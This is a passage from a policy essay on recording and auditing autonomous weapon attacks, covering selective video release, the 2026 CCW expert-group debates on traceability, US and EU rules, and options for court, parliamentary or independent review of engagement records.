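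On 16 December the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would not release the full video to the public, although members of the armed services committees could see it. By then, Congress had added a provision to its annual defense bill that withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the committees unedited video of the boat strikes. Trump signed the bill on 18 December. The provision shows that legislators can impose a financial penalty for secrecy, but it did not require the Pentagon to publish the video.

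People controlled the weapons in all three cases, and an autonomous weapon's files would belong to the same kinds of institution.

### How authentic clips mislead

An authentic recording can still mislead people. Trump's clip would have passed a hash check if the military had sealed it in advance, because the explosion was real. The clip was misleading because of where it stopped, and the excerpt that Yates saw was misleading in a similar way.

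Choosing between attacks has a larger effect than cutting the video of one attack. Suppose an army's drones make thousands of attacks, and the army publishes 50 videos in which every target is plainly military. Critics think that 10% of the attacks are wrongful, while the army says 2%. The value of the 50 videos depends on who picked them:

| | If 10% of attacks are wrongful | If 2% are wrongful |
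|---|---|---|
| Chance that 50 attacks drawn at random are all proper | 0.5% | 36% |
| Chance that the army can find 50 proper attacks to publish | 100% | 100% |

If an outsider had drawn the 50 videos at random, the result would be about 70 times as likely under the army's figure as under the critics'. If the army picked them, the result would be equally likely under both figures, so the videos would be no evidence about the error rate, and neither would 500 more picked the same way.

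Leaked records can also mislead, because the leaker chooses which ones to publish. Records of ten wrongful attacks prove that those attacks took place, and may be enough to prosecute someone, but they don't show whether the ten were most of an army's wrongful attacks or a tiny fraction of them.

Two rules would limit the damage. The first would set in advance when every released recording starts and ends, for example from the weapon's activation until an hour after the last shot. Under that rule, a recording of the boat strike would have included the survivors. The second would let someone outside the army choose from a numbered list of attacks which recordings to release. The hash scheme would let that person check that the files were the ones the army had sealed, but the army would still have to agree to hand them over.

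### What states were asked to accept

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a text. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, contained no duty to record engagements. Under the draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and respond to incidents that may involve violations of IHL. So an army would have had to investigate if it had reason to suspect a violation. Heyns's proposal went much further, because it would have covered every lethal use.

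A later draft, from July 2026, came closer to requiring records. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in that draft that required "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability". Traceability in the full sense means that someone can use records to trace a system's outputs and the human decisions behind them. A weapon probably could not meet that standard without storing much of the engagement record.

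States argued about these terms on 2 September 2026. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the morning session, and the United Nations transcript of the afternoon show how far apart they were:

| | Traceability | Paragraph on internal investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Wanted a definition first | Wanted to delete it as interference in internal affairs |
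| United States | Had "serious concerns" and offered a text that mentioned only reliability | Wanted "should" instead of "must" |
| United Arab Emirates | Said there was no agreed definition | Wanted to tie it to existing obligations |
| United Kingdom | Preferred to mention only explainability | Did not comment |
| Pakistan | Wanted to keep it | Wanted to keep it |
| Peru | Wanted to keep it | Would have accepted dropping the word "internal" |

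Pakistan gave the clearest defence of traceability and explainability. Its delegate said that unless they are built into a system, nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after it has operated. Turkey said it was not yet settled how to decide which individual is responsible when no human intervened in the targeting. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, replied that the draft contained terms such as traceability precisely because of this difficulty.

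Britain's delegate objected that traceability does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. That narrower meaning would still require keeping the images a drone analysed, since nobody could otherwise reconstruct why it gave one truck a score of 0.91. But it would leave out the report on civilian traffic that the officer read before switching the drone on, and that report may be the best evidence of a crime.

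In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the paragraph on investigations now contained only "the essence that is needed", without interfering in internal matters. He had also added an explanation of what the disputed technical terms required. That afternoon, according to the transcript, Peru welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as those three.

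The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September, after further changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, includes In den Bosch's summary of the report. He listed a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He mentioned neither traceability nor recording, but his speech was short and the report may still cover them. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

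According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. An auditor who wanted to rerun an attack would need the trained model, which a state could similarly withhold as proprietary.

The adopted definition of an autonomous weapon raises a further problem for record-keeping. The lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) quotes it as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Sari points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and a third device may fire, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. The record of one attack could then be spread across several units or allied countries, and even if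 each kept its own part properly, nobody might be responsible for the complete record.

In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the group had recommended that the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, endorse the text and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Neither recommendation called for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, and Austria and the ICRC also wanted negotiations. Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. The report is not a treaty, so it does not by itself oblige any state to make its weapons traceable.

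Even the states that defended traceability were not asking for outsiders to have access to the records. Pakistan's delegate stressed that "internal" was the key word in the paragraph on investigations, and that each state could design its own mechanism. The dispute was mostly about whether an army must be able to reconstruct its own attacks. An army could meet every requirement on records in the July draft without showing the records to anyone else.

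### Traceability as national policy

The US Department of Defense adopted traceability as one of five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. It promised to develop and deploy AI so that relevant personnel understand the technology, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The department's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons also requires that relevant personnel can audit and explain the technologies and data sources in these weapons.

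Both documents mainly concern how developers build a system. Neither specifies which files an army must keep after an attack or for how long, and "relevant personnel" does not include a court or a victim's family. Both are also policies that the department can rewrite. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed of adoption first, and a programme manager in a hurry can easily cut a recorder because it doesn't help the weapon hit its target. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive, so legislators should at least learn if the department removes the auditing rule.

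The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, be able to log events automatically. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the requirement would not apply to military software that selects people to attack.

### Secret institutions with opaque machines

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this a "double black box". In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, she argues that AI makes national security agencies harder to hold to account because they are already secretive and the software is hard to understand. The public cannot see how an agency uses AI, and the officials who use it may not know why it reached its conclusion.

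Opaque models and secret operations are each easier to handle alone. Outside researchers can test an opaque commercial model by changing its inputs, as they did with the driving models. An inspector with a security clearance can at least get an explanation of a secret operation run by people. When a secret operation relies on an opaque model, the inspector may get a file that nobody with access can interpret, and the outside researchers who might be able to interpret it can't see it. Deeks looks to Congress and inspectors general for stronger oversight, and to less obvious checks such as allies and technology companies.

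Defenders of internal audits can reply that an army does not need publicity to correct its weapons. It has its own reasons to stop them from wasting missiles on farm trucks or hitting its own soldiers, and engineers may speak more frankly in private.

The US Air Force investigates serious crashes twice. A safety investigation, meant only to prevent future crashes, promises some witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak frankly. A separate accident investigation produces a report for the public and the victims' families. Both investigations can use facts such as flight data. An army could divide its inquiries into drone attacks the same way, keeping engineers' opinions private but giving the engagement record to the investigators who write the public report.

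So internal audits can work for repairs, but they work best when the army itself suffers from the fault. When an air force loses a pilot and an aircraft in a crash, it wants to know the cause. If a drone kills a farmer whom the log lists as a fighter, the army may not suffer from the error at all. Deeks is also concerned with whether citizens can know that agencies acting in their name obey the law, and even a good repair doesn't show them that if it is secret.

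### Between secrecy and publication

A state can show a record to a court without making it public. Under a British law of 2013, for example, judges in civil cases can examine secret material that the claimant isn't allowed to see. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the material and argues on the claimant's behalf, but usually can't discuss it with the claimant.

That restriction would be especially harmful in a case about a drone attack. The advocate might see a man beside the truck in the video whom the farmer's family could identify at once, but the advocate couldn't ask them without permission. A court could reduce the problem by taking detailed statements from the family first, or by ordering the army to release a single blurred frame.

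Some courts have handled such records with less secrecy. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, killing dozens of people. When victims' relatives sued Germany, a civilian court in Bonn examined the jets' infrared footage and radio traffic as evidence. It dismissed the claim in 2013, finding that Klein had not breached his duties.

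Closed review by a parliament is quicker, because legislators don't have to wait for a victim to sue. They can also cut budgets, as Hegseth found. However, they may watch a video only once, without an expert to explain what the sensor could have missed, and then describe it along party lines. Committees would learn more if they chose which attacks to examine and if cleared specialists could keep working on the complete files. They also need a way to check that the files are complete. The Dutch defence ministry told the Hawija inquiry that its footage did not exist, although the footage was in an archive.

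Delayed release suits information that loses its value to the enemy over time. Altmann's suggested wait of some months, probably not much more than a year, seems reasonable for most video of an attack. The scores and release rule could stay secret for longer. A deadline works best if the law sets it in advance and the ministry has to apply for any extension with a reason specific to that file, because otherwise the ministry can delay indefinitely by doing nothing.

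During the wait, though, rain and traffic destroy evidence on the ground and witnesses move away. Investigators should therefore visit the site at once, even if they can't see the video until the following year. Their account would also be more independent if they wrote it before they knew what the drone had recorded.

A trusted intermediary looks most promising for a comparison with soldiers. An outside body could hold encrypted copies of the records, draw 300 engagements at random and examine them in a secure room with the army's engineers present. It could then publish a few numbers that would not help an enemy hide targets, such as how many of the 300 files were complete, how many attacks it judged wrongful and how many it could not resolve.

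The intermediary would need access to the attack sites as well as the files, or it would repeat the software's mistakes. It would also need permission to publish unfavorable findings. The ICRC raises violations with governments confidentially, and they let its staff into prisons partly because it rarely speaks in public. That arrangement can improve an army's conduct, but outsiders can't learn from it whether machines or soldiers make more wrongful attacks. An intermediary may also need the consent of the states involved before it can do anything, as the fact-finding commission that MSF approached did.

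States that think their weapons perform well have some reason to let outsiders sample their records, because a clean result from a random sample would persuade people whom hand-picked clips would not. States that suspect a bad result have strong reason to refuse, but so do states that only fear leaks, so a refusal doesn't prove that a weapon is worse than soldiers. Heyns, however, put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy these weapons, and a government doesn't meet it by citing records that it won't let anyone else sample.
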